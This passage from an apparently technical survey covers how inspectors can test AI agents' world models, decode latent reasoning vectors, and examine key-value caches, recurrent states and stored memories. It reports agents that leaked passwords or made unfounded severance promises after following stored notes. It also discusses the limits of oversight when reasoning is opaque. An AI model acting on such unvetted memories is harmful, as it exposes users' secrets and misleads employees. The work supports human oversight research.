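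Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent that cares only about the next step can make choices that put no limit on the transition probabilities. For instance, if pressing the button is always the best way to open the door at the next step, the agent will press it whether it works 1% or 99% of the time. Such an agent doesn't need a world model, and if it has one, this method couldn't find it.

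An inspector usually wants to know what the agent takes to be true, including its mistakes. The same questions can reveal this if the inspector instead assumes that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model. If the warehouse agent switches at k = 8, the chance of opening in its model is roughly 40%, which the inspector can compare with the true 70%. But from the choices alone, the inspector can't rule out that the agent has the right probability and is bad at working out which bet is better. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate what a poor planner knows, and that a probe might succeed where their method fails.

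### Testing a street map through taxi routes

Many networks don't take goals as input and only continue a sequence, so an inspector can't offer them bets. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests for such networks that compare the continuations a network allows with those the real environment allows.

A network can pass the most obvious test, whether its next step is legal, without having learned anything about the world it is supposed to model. In one of the paper's examples, two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full. Only longer sequences that would overfill a column reveal that the program doesn't track how full the columns are.

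The team therefore used two tests based on longer continuations:

- **Compression:** two histories that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations. If the warehouse agent can reach the junction by two routes, and everything else is equal, the same moves should be possible afterwards.
- **Distinction:** two histories that lead to different states should allow different continuations, and the network should get those differences right.

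For each pair of histories, the test finds the shortest continuations that the network allows after one but not after the other. Precision is the share of these continuations that actually separate the two states, and recall is the share of the true separating continuations that the network gets right. When both histories lead to the same state, no continuation should separate them, so precision is 0 if the test finds any.

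The team trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan, using a street graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and another from random walks. All scores run from 0 to 1:

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
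|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys but did badly on both tests. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, and had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

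Compression is a harsh test because it relies on a fixed cutoff. The team counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave each of its turns a probability above 1%, so a turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another counts as a difference. But the scores were also consistent with a more practical measure, how well the networks coped when some of their turns were changed. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns.

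These results fit the theorem, even though the networks succeeded with poor maps. The shortest-route network was good at a narrow set of journeys, and detours took it outside that set. The network trained on the most varied routes had the best map. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, where a network trained on championship games did badly on both tests and one trained on random games did well.

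### Testing physics by setting new tasks

Another way to test for a world model is to teach the network something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by some of the same researchers, calls this an inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise one way instead of another when the data allow both. Probes in this field usually read activations, but this one doesn't.

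For the warehouse agent, the test would go as follows:

1. Give each state of the environment a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the network on a few histories with the labels of the states they lead to.
3. Ask the copy to label new histories.
4. Repeat with many random labellings.

If the network represents the environment by its true states, two histories that lead to the same state should get the same label, whatever the labels are, and histories that lead to different states should often get different labels. The paper scores the two properties separately because a network that gave every history the same label would score perfectly on the first and fail the second.

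In the largest experiment, the team trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the next position had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on tasks that depend on the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which are the quantities in Newton's laws. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

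They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true state recovered the correct law.

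That comparison favors the comparison model, because the true state includes the masses. A small planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. A network given only positions therefore has little information about the size of the force, even if it has learned Newton's laws perfectly. This may explain part of the failure, but is unlikely to explain such odd formulas.

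After training on Othello games, the transformer scored 0.703 for treating equal boards alike, no better than the 0.708 of an untrained network. Among the architectures tested, those with better scores also did better when they learned new tasks about the board, such as judging which colour had more discs. The score therefore helps predict how well an architecture will learn such tasks, even if people disagree about whether it measures a world model.

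### Is the model missing, or did the test fail to bring it out?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the planetary network failed because of how the original team presented the data. That team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. When Liu and colleagues applied linear probes to these vectors in the released network, they recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. They conclude that a network without a good map of space can't work out distances, and so can't work out a force that depends on them.

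This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The probes tested only the vectors at the network's input, and later layers can combine and correct them. A network that predicts positions with an R² above 0.9999 must have accurate information about position somewhere.

Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. They varied how many past positions the network could use and probed it for the gravitational force, which Newton used to explain planetary motion, and for quantities describing the shape of the whole orbit, which Kepler had earlier identified as an ellipse.

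| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The networks given more past positions predicted future positions more accurately. Liu and colleagues conclude that these networks fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, while the networks given only two positions calculate forces. If so, a network can fail a test for Newton's laws because it has learned a different model that predicts orbits as well or better.

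The evidence for this is weaker than the R² values make it look. Each simulated system had one planet and the same gravitational constant, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which was part of the input. The force might therefore be easy to read from an untrained network too. Liu and colleagues also used only probes. Changing the ellipse in the network's internal state could test whether the network uses it. If it does, the planet's predicted position should move onto the new orbit.

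The original researchers argue against ordinary probes because several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and a probe can't determine which one the network relies on. Their taxi results support this, since a probe found the right intersection more than 90% of the time in networks whose routes were inconsistent. In Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks, what a probe could read similarly differed from what the network did. A behavioural test avoids this problem by measuring what the network does.

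A behavioural failure has several possible causes. The network may lack the information, or have it in a form that the new task doesn't use. It may also use the information well only in familiar situations. Further training makes the result harder to interpret, because it then also depends on the training examples and procedure, not just on what the network had already learned.

Whether behavior is enough evidence depends on the claim. If a routing system fails on detours, a company that needs it to cope with road closures has reason enough not to rely on it, whether or not its activations encode a map. But a regulator who wants to establish that a model lacks some piece of dangerous knowledge can't accept the model's failure on a test as proof, because a better prompt or a little more training might bring the knowledge out.

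Running both kinds of test on the same network would help to distinguish the explanations. Suppose the warehouse agent fails to treat two routes to the junction as equivalent, but a probe can read the door's state after either route. If changing that state in the activations redirects the agent after only one route, the agent uses the information only after that route. If the change has no effect after either route, the agent must be choosing its turn in some other way. Neither the behavioural test nor the probe alone could distinguish these cases.

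## Decoding reasoning that is carried out in vectors

An agent that reasons in vectors leaves no text for an overseer to read, but the overseer may still be able to decode its intermediate results. Researchers have done this with small models that solve school arithmetic problems. They disagree about how much the models rely on the decoded results, and on some tasks the models do not need the vectors at all.

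### How a model reasons without choosing words

An ordinary language model turns its final activation at the last token, h, into a probability for every word in its vocabulary, chooses a word and takes that word's vector as its next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut (chain of continuous thought), which skips the choice. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, use a similar loop:

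Ordinary model: next input = e(word), with word ~ softmax(W h)

Coconut: next input = h

CODI: next input = g(h)

Here W gives every word a score, e looks up a word's vector, and g is a small two-layer network. Each vector fed back is called a latent. The model usually produces six latents between an opening and a closing marker and then writes its answer. Every latent adds to the model's opaque serial depth.

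Looped models reuse layers instead of adding positions. If H stands for the activations of all the tokens and F for a block of layers, each pass computes

H′ = F(H)

and only the last pass leads to a word. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, prove that both kinds of latent reasoning can do work in parallel that a written chain of thought has to do in sequence. To add eight numbers, a model that writes down each sum needs seven steps, but a latent model with large enough vectors needs only three passes. A single latent may therefore contain several intermediate results, and an inspector shouldn't assume that each one corresponds to one written step.

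Both Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions. For Coconut, Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write its solutions out. They then replaced the first written step with latents, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remained. The training error counts only the text after the latents, so a latent has to help predict that text but doesn't have to reproduce the step it replaced. The model solved 34.1% of GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, when trained in these stages, but only 14.4% when training went straight to the last stage, which is no better than the 16.5% of a model trained to answer immediately.

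CODI jointly trains one network to write out the solution (the teacher task) and to answer after six latent vectors (the student task). A third loss term pulls the student's activations towards the teacher's at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:".

loss = α × teacher error + β × student error + γ × average over layers of |h_teacher − h_student|

Removing the third term cut GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8k from 43.7% to 24.5%. The model trained with it nearly matched the 44.1% of a version that writes out its reasoning, and answered about 2.7 times as fast. Looped models don't need this kind of supervision. Developers can train them on ordinary text from the start and score only the output of the last pass, so training doesn't push the earlier passes to match steps that a person would write.

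### Checking whether the model needs its latents

Hao and colleagues found a pattern in Coconut's latents that looked like a search through several possibilities at once. Their test, ProsQA, gives a model a list of invented facts, such as "every bompus is a wumpus", and asks which of two categories something belongs to. In one example, they made the model switch to words after its first latent, and it spread its probability over four categories, with 0.33 on the most likely. After the second latent, it put 0.87 on a category that could be reached only through one of the other three. They concluded that the model explores several paths in parallel and drops the bad ones. Coconut answered 97.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning.

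Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, began by asking whether the model needs its latents at all. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and of a Llama model with about a billion parameters on three datasets: ProsQA, a simpler logic task called PrOntoQA, and GSM8k-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8k. They then inserted the closing marker early, after anywhere from zero to five latents, and recorded when the answer stopped changing. The table gives the average share of its reasoning that each model had used by then:

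| Base model and task | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, arithmetic | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-2, PrOntoQA | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama, arithmetic | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama, PrOntoQA | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama, ProsQA | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the logic tasks, the latent models had nearly always reached their final answer before the first latent. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced every latent with the average latent for its position, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points on these tasks but fell by 5.8 to 31.5 points on arithmetic.

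Coconut's advantage over written reasoning on ProsQA seems to come from its training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained further models, each of which could answer immediately, after written reasoning or after latents, using the same weights. On the logic tasks, immediate answers were as accurate as Coconut's latent answers and within 0.4 points of CODI's. In the original Coconut paper, a version with the same staged training but fixed filler tokens in place of latents had already scored 96.6% on ProsQA.

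The model may really have been searching, as it appeared to be, in the run that Hao and colleagues examined, but it didn't need to search to answer. PrOntoQA doesn't require a search, since always moving to the category that appears most often in the question solves every problem.

An inspector of the warehouse agent should run the same check first. Suppose the agent produces six latents at the junction, and removing all of them leaves its turn unchanged in 198 of 200 runs (invented figures). The agent can choose its turn without the latents, even if the word "open" is readable in every one, so the inspector should look for information about the door in the activations that come before them.

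### Searching backwards for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to decode the latents only on arithmetic, the one task on which the models needed them. They applied the model's own output step to each latent, as the logit lens does, and kept the ten highest-ranked words. Shen and colleagues had already used a similar method on CODI. When the model answered correctly, they found the right intermediate results among the top five words for 97.1% of problems with one such result, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three.

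Dilgren and Wiegreffe look for the whole solution. Their search starts at the answer and works backwards, checking that the numbers each step needs appear at an earlier position than its result. One of their examples asks how long Carmen spent on puzzles if she takes 10 minutes over a crossword and 5 over a sudoku, and solved 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. These are some of the high-ranked words in the Coconut version of GPT-2:

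| Position | Words near the top of the list | Part of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 | Numbers for the first product |
| 2 | 30 | 10 × 3 |
| 3 | "whereas", "plus" | None |
| 4 | 5, 8 | Numbers for the second product |
| 5 | 40 | 5 × 8 |
| 6 | 30 | The first product again |
| 7 | 70 | 30 + 40 |

The search finds 70 at the answer and looks for 30 and 40 before it. It then finds 5 and 8 before the 40, and 10 and 3 before the 30, so it counts the solution as found. The lists also contain numbers that the solution doesn't use, such as 20, 44 and 370. A search through ten words per position could sometimes succeed by luck.

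In the Coconut version of GPT-2, the search found the dataset's own solution for 54% of correctly answered problems. The figure rose to 65% when alternative solutions counted, and to 93% when the search could also use numbers from the question. For the other three models, the search found a solution for 65–71% of correctly answered problems when it could use numbers from the question, but only 8–17% when it could not. These models' latents mostly contain the results of calculations rather than the numbers that went into them.

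When the models answered wrongly, the search found a correct solution in 24–36% of cases, usually ranked below a wrong one. As a control, the researchers searched for solutions to five other problems of the same length and found at least one of them only 2–8% of the time. This control is rather easy to pass because a solution to another problem usually ends in a different number, so the search tends to reject it at the first check. A harder test would be to search for a wrong solution that uses the same question's numbers and reaches the same answer.

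The method also misses some solutions. In one problem, the model appeared to add three numbers at once, while the written solution added them in two steps. In another, it seemed to represent 30% as 30, while the written solution used 30/100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore consider their figures a lower bound on how interpretable the models are.

### Decoding without a known solution

An inspector usually doesn't know which solution to look for, especially when the model is wrong. For this case, Dilgren and Wiegreffe propose verified decoding:

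1. Take the highest-ranked whole number at each latent as the result of a step.
2. List the sums, differences, products and quotients that could have produced it from numbers in the question or at earlier positions.
3. Change a number in the question, run the model again and see whether the result changes as the candidate step predicts. Do this three times.
4. Link the steps together, working back from the answer.

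In a problem about medals, Ali has 22 and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, and the question asks for the total. The highest-ranked number at the third latent was 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. Changing the question distinguishes the two:

| Change to the question | If the step is 5 + 22 − 10 | If the step is 22 − 5 | Number at the third latent |
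|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

The method then verified 22 + 17 = 39 at the fifth latent and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer, which is a correct solution.

For the Coconut version of GPT-2, the method produced a complete verified solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, 84% when it had to pass two and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 67% figure is the most informative, because the wrong candidate in the medal problem also passed one test. The share was up to 62 percentage points lower when the model's answer was wrong, so the lack of a verified solution is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. With the larger Llama model as the base, Coconut's figures dropped by as much as 49 points, while CODI's changed little.

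All these tests used 460 problems chosen to suit the method, in which each number was different and formed a single token. The tests also changed the question rather than the latent. If 17 becomes 18 when Ali has 23 medals, the latent is following the calculation, but the answer could still depend on a second copy of the calculation somewhere else. Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the model uses the solutions they decode, but they cite an earlier study of CODI that patched activations and confirmed that the model needed the intermediate results in its latents.

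Other researchers train a decoder to turn latents into sentences. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes a system with such a decoder. On about half of the questions, the decoder's text contained every intermediate result in the right order. The paper also compares pairs of questions that differ in one intermediate value. The decoded text usually showed the new value, and the model's answer agreed with the text far more often than in the comparison systems.

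A decoder can also produce false details, as the verbaliser in a natural language autoencoder can. The decoder in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) sometimes produced "Ethan" instead of "Eliza" or "miles" instead of "meters". The paper treats these errors as trivial because the arithmetic was right, but they would matter to an inspector who wants to know where an agent is going or how far.

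### Readable patterns in models without latents

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) looked for the same readable patterns in models that lack the mechanism supposed to produce them. Their main control was trained in stages like Coconut but used learned filler tokens, so no vector passed from one position to the next. It showed the same apparent search on ProsQA. On arithmetic, its filler positions contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI's latents did. The patterns therefore can't be evidence that feeding vectors back has produced a special kind of reasoning.

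This doesn't make the patterns meaningless. A network can compute intermediate results at filler positions too, and the control's accuracy on arithmetic fell when the team removed them:

| Model (GPT-2) | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
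| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut's fall to 7.7% probably overstates how much its latents compute. A model trained to answer immediately gets about 16%, so part of the loss must come from testing Coconut under conditions that weren't in its training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models, which can answer in three ways, avoid this problem. On arithmetic, their latents made much less difference, with results ranging from 5.9 points better to 2.4 points worse than answering immediately.

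Aswal and colleagues also ran the models on one question while inserting the latents from another. On arithmetic, inserting all the latents together moved Coconut and CODI strongly towards the other question's answer, but on ProsQA it had no effect. Even on ProsQA, though, amplifying by a factor of up to 100 the directions to which Coconut's output was most sensitive changed more answers than amplifying random directions. The team concludes that latents influence a model to varying degrees, and that "used" and "unused" are too crude as categories. Such amplification is far outside the model's normal range, so the result shows that latents can affect answers on ProsQA but not that they ordinarily do.

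The result that casts the most doubt on latent reasoning comes from larger models. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained Coconut versions of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and swapped latents between unrelated multiple-choice questions. Only 8–23% of the answers changed, and accuracy hardly moved. Swapping written reasoning instead changed 53–75% of the answers and sharply reduced accuracy. Pushing latents along a probe's direction also had little effect on how the models responded to harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues describe the latents as placeholders.

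### The case for latents that carry meaning

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion with Coconut and CODI models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear map from latents to the activations the same model has when it writes out its steps. Mapping the latents raised their cosine similarity to those activations by 0.61. Rotating an early latent towards one from a similar solved problem changed 21.5% of answers, and nudging it in the direction that made the correct answer more likely changed 24.1%. Such edits raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points on maths and common-sense questions.

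Chang and colleagues describe the latents as faithful, compressed versions of the reasoning steps, but some of their own results count against this. Removing all the latents changed only 10.7% of answers, and transplanting latents from another problem changed 2.5%, compared with 95.0% for transplanted written reasoning. The nudge also doesn't show that the latent had carried the answer, because the researchers computed the nudge's direction from the correct answer and report no random edit of the same size for comparison. The edits do show that a small change to an early latent can affect the model's output.

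### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. Zhang and colleagues trained the models for their swapping and steering tests on PrOntoQA, then tested them on general-knowledge questions, harmful requests and questions about opinions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that models don't need latents even on PrOntoQA, so there was little reason to expect latents to matter on tasks for which the models had never learned to use them. Zhang and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about Coconut as a general method, but they are weak evidence about models trained and tested on arithmetic, where every study that removed latents found at least some effect.

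Removing a latent tests whether the model needs it, while editing one tests whether the latent can change the answer. If the model has another way to reach the same answer, removing a latent may have little effect even though editing it changes the answer. The small effect of removal in Chang and colleagues' study therefore doesn't contradict the larger effect of their edits. To show that a decoded number matters, an inspector would have to change that number inside the latent and check that the answer changes to match. In the puzzle problem, changing the 40 to 50 should change the answer from 70 to 80.

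Whether a model searches in parallel may also depend on how it first learned to use latents. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a study in which models trained from scratch to reason in latents searched in parallel on ProsQA, while models that had first learned ordinary language did not. If so, the method allows parallel search, as Hao and colleagues claimed, but the model they thought was doing it was not.

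### Larger models and other kinds of training

The encouraging results all come from small models that produced six latents on problems with short solutions, far shorter than the dozens of steps over which some agents plan. Even on these problems, the latents were harder to read when the solution was longer. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, the backwards search found 99% of two-step solutions but 38% of five-step ones. For CODI, it found 85% and 20%.

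Even when the readouts work, they seem to miss some of the information in the latents. Shen and colleagues turned the intermediate results decoded from CODI's latents into short written solutions and trained GPT-2 on them. It scored 34.0% on GSM8k, or 35.7% when the solutions included the arithmetic signs, compared with CODI's 43.7%. The training method may explain some of the gap, but the latents may also contain information that a list of words can't express.

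The latents are probably readable in large part because the models were trained on written solutions. Coconut's latents replace written steps one by one, and CODI's learn from a network that writes the same steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their methods may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, and they cite a study of a looped model in which the vocabulary readout became less meaningful as the number of passes grew. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result would do even less to keep latents close to words. So far, developers have had trouble teaching latent reasoning without written solutions. Coconut scored only 14.4% without them, but that was with a small model and a simple training method.

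If the warehouse agent learned its latents purely from rewards for deliveries, the inspector would have no written solutions to search for in them and perhaps no vocabulary to project them onto. The inspector could still end the agent's reasoning early, train a probe on each latent to predict the door's state, and transplant latents from a run with the door closed. These tests could show whether the door's state affects the agent's turn through the latents, but they wouldn't reveal a plan that nobody had thought to look for.

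## Inspecting memories and weights that change during use

Latents usually disappear once the agent has answered. Other parts of its internal state last for a whole task or for months of work, so what an inspector found in March may no longer be true in June. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning (CL), according to what changes and how long the change lasts:

| Level | What changes | When the information is lost |
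|---|---|---|
| CL1, in-context | The context window and the activations computed from it | When the session ends |
| CL2, storage-based | Notes, vectors or other records outside the model | When someone deletes or overwrites them |
| CL3, parameter-based | The model's weights | When later training overwrites them or the developer restores an older version |

An agent can learn at all three levels at once.

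### What a key-value cache holds

Looking for the door's state only in the cache entries for the words "door open" in the warehouse agent's log can mislead, and Li (2026) shows why in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*. In his experiments, a prompt contained an order's status and a rule, such as cancelling an order only if its status is pending. When Li replaced only the cache entries for the status with those for a different status, the models still decided by the old one. The decision changed completely when he also recomputed everything after the status.

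The models worked out the decision while reading the prompt and stored it at later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks. Replacing the entries at the eight most influential of these positions produced 74–79% of the full change, compared with at most 3.5% for eight random ones. Li also flipped the decision by changing one word of the rule while keeping the status the same. Transplanting the later entries carried over the new decision, but transplanting the entries for the changed word did not. An inspector who edits only the entries for "door open" might therefore wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the door. When a model wrote out its reasoning before deciding, editing the status alone was enough to change the decision, because the model referred back to the status.

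A cache can also contain information that the model barely uses. In *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, Wu and Shomali (2026) told models what several boxes contained, then instructed them to swap the contents of two boxes. They hid the descriptions so that only the instruction, which named no items, was visible. The models could say what was in a box at most 6% of the time. The researchers then trained an add-on that changed how the models read the cache but not its contents, and the models answered correctly from the same entries 75–100% of the time.

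In the unmodified models, such entries mainly determined which other parts of the text the models used. In one code example, b was 18, c was 20, and the line a = b + 1 led to the answer 19. When the researchers replaced that line's cache entries with those from a = c + 1, the model answered with c's value plus one (21 here) in 64% of cases. It never did so when they also hid the line that gave c's value.

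Li found conclusions in the cache, while Wu and Shomali found mostly directions. The tasks may explain the difference. Li's models could compute a decision as soon as they had both the rule and the status, but in Wu and Shomali's tasks, nothing before the question indicated which box or variable it would be about.

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) shows that the keys and values in a standard transformer's cache can be recomputed exactly from the residual stream, so the cache contains no additional information. An inspector with a full recording of the residual stream can therefore use ordinary probes, provided they cover the right tokens. This doesn't work if software has edited the cache or loaded one that was not computed from text.

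### What a recurrent state holds

Mamba and similar language models carry information forward in a state of fixed size, so long texts force them to discard some of it. Gated DeltaNet, a related design, stores a matrix S and updates it at every token:

S′ = α(S − βk(kᵀS)) + βkvᵀ

The token supplies a key k and a value v. α sets how much of the old state is kept, β sets how strongly the model writes, and kᵀS is the value already stored under that key. If α and β are both 1 and k is (1, 0), the update replaces the first row of S with v and leaves the second row unchanged. A later token with the same key would erase "door open", and one with an overlapping key, such as (0.6, 0.8), would partly overwrite it.

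In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct a text from Mamba's final state, then measured what was lost. For the smallest model, the reconstruction's overlap with the original fell from 98.6% for texts of 4 tokens to 66.6% for texts of 256. The decoder lost numbers most often, omitting 50.8% of those in news text for the smallest model and 22.7% for one about ten times as large. It also tended to lose organisation names and words from early in the text. A reconstruction can be fluent and wrong, as when "42" came back as "57", so an inspector should check a decoded aisle number against the log before trusting it.

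Many transformer tools carry over to recurrent models. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) found that steering vectors, the tuned lens and probes all worked, although steering often had a smaller effect. Adding a vector to the recurrent state once, before the answer began, could make a model write in French. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) adapted a tool that finds which components a computation depends on. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it is still an open question how recurrent states store information and how to trace an edit's effects through later updates.

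Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, applied the Jacobian lens to the recurrent state as well as the residual stream. They looked for concepts that a model needed but that its prompt did not mention. The table gives Mamba-2's scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the concept is nearer the top of the lens's list of words. The last column gives the scores for a control in which the researchers scrambled the state's coordinates.

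| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Both | Both, state scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |
| Word association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 |

In a question about the US state that contains the Space Needle, "Seattle" stayed at the top of the list for the recurrent state at one layer until the end of the prompt, but disappeared from the list for the residual stream for several words. In a question about birthstones, the month appeared only in the residual stream. An inspector should therefore read both the recurrent state and the residual stream.

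Editing was less successful than reading. When Wang and Reid exchanged one concept for another in both places, Mamba-2 gave the answer that fitted the new concept in only 7 of 90 two-step questions, though it had answered only 25 correctly without any edit. A different kind of edit put the new concept among the model's five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials on a simpler naming task, but on two-step questions the models often named the concept instead of reasoning from it.

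An inspector may also want to know what a single token added to the state. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder whose features have the same form as one write, kvᵀ, so that a feature can replace the write. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions in a small Qwen model, replacing the write disturbed the model's predictions less than deleting it. This is a modest test, because even a rough copy should do better than deletion. In a larger Qwen model, the replacement did no better than chance at the location tested. Different training runs produced almost entirely different features, so an inspector can't reuse the labels from one run in another.

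### Readable notes with unexpected effects

Text notes are readable and easy to search, and software can list every line that has changed since last week. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* adds that inspectors should be able to tell how the agent retrieves a note and detach the note store from the model. It also says the agent should mention the notes it uses in its written reasoning.

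A note that looks harmless when an agent saves it can cause damage later. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that saved a note on how to run a routine health check, followed it in a later session and exposed passwords. In another case, an agent handled two emails offering severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000, stored a summary that gave these amounts as the range for European staff, and later promised a third employee £20,000. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such memories "silently authoritative" because the agent treats something from a passing exchange as established knowledge.

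Al-Tawaha and colleagues froze copies of an agent's memory at several points and tested each copy with the same requests, without letting the tests add to it. They attributed an unsafe reply to memory only if the same model replied safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. Such replies became more common as memories accumulated, even though nobody was attacking the agent. The trend held when the researchers shuffled the order of the stored interactions. Most of the test requests had already caused problems in a pilot, so the rates overstate the risk in ordinary use, but randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at a lower level.

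### Deleting or editing one memory and replaying the task

To find out what a particular note does, an inspector can change it and run the same task again:

1. Save the agent's notes, its weights and the state of the simulator just before the decision.
2. Replay the decision many times without any change, because the agent may act partly at random.
3. Delete the note and replay the decision from the same point.
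4. Restore the note, change what it says, and replay again.
5. Do the same with an unrelated note as a control.

Suppose the warehouse agent's note says "door open" (all figures are invented):

| Change to the notes | Left turns in 100 replays |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Delete "door open" | 93 |
| Change it to "door closed" | 9 |
| Delete an unrelated note | 95 |
| Delete "door open" and the daily summary | 51 |

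Deleting the note has almost no effect, but the agent clearly uses notes about the door. The agent later wrote in its daily summary that the route through the loading bay is clear. An inspector who tested only deletion would have concluded that the agent ignored its notes.

*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) found the same problem in tests of language-model agents, which could often reconstruct a deleted record from pieces stored elsewhere. Deleting everything derived from the record prevented this, but only when the system had kept a complete log of where its stored data came from.

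Another approach keeps the memory fixed and changes the situation. *MemHarness* (2026) contains 2,000 such tests. In one, an agent looking for a mug retrieves advice from memory to stop checking drawers and search open surfaces. This is good advice if the drawer in front of the agent is empty, but the edited version puts a mug in that drawer, so the agent should ignore the advice. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) tests for false memories without waiting for an answer, by measuring how the agent's activations shift when it receives a question about changed circumstances.

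### Vector memories and trained caches

If a vector store keeps the original passages, an inspector can read them and needs special tools only to explain why the software retrieved one passage rather than another. If the store keeps only vectors, the inspector has to train a decoder to recover text from them.

Trained caches are harder to inspect because no entry corresponds to a particular word. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) describes a Cartridge as a key-value cache that replaces a long document and is 10 to 100 times smaller. Training adjusts the cache, but not the model's weights, until the model answers questions about the document much as it would with the full text in its context. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025) describes the trained keys as routers that different Cartridges can share, which suggests looking for a document's content mainly in the values.

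If the document still exists, the inspector can ask the model the same questions twice, once with the document and once with the Cartridge, and compare the answers. Matching answers are evidence only about the kinds of question asked, and the Cartridge could still be wrong about a passage that no question covered. The replay test also works here, but the inspector can swap only whole caches unless someone has found which entries hold the fact in question.

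### Writing to weights during use

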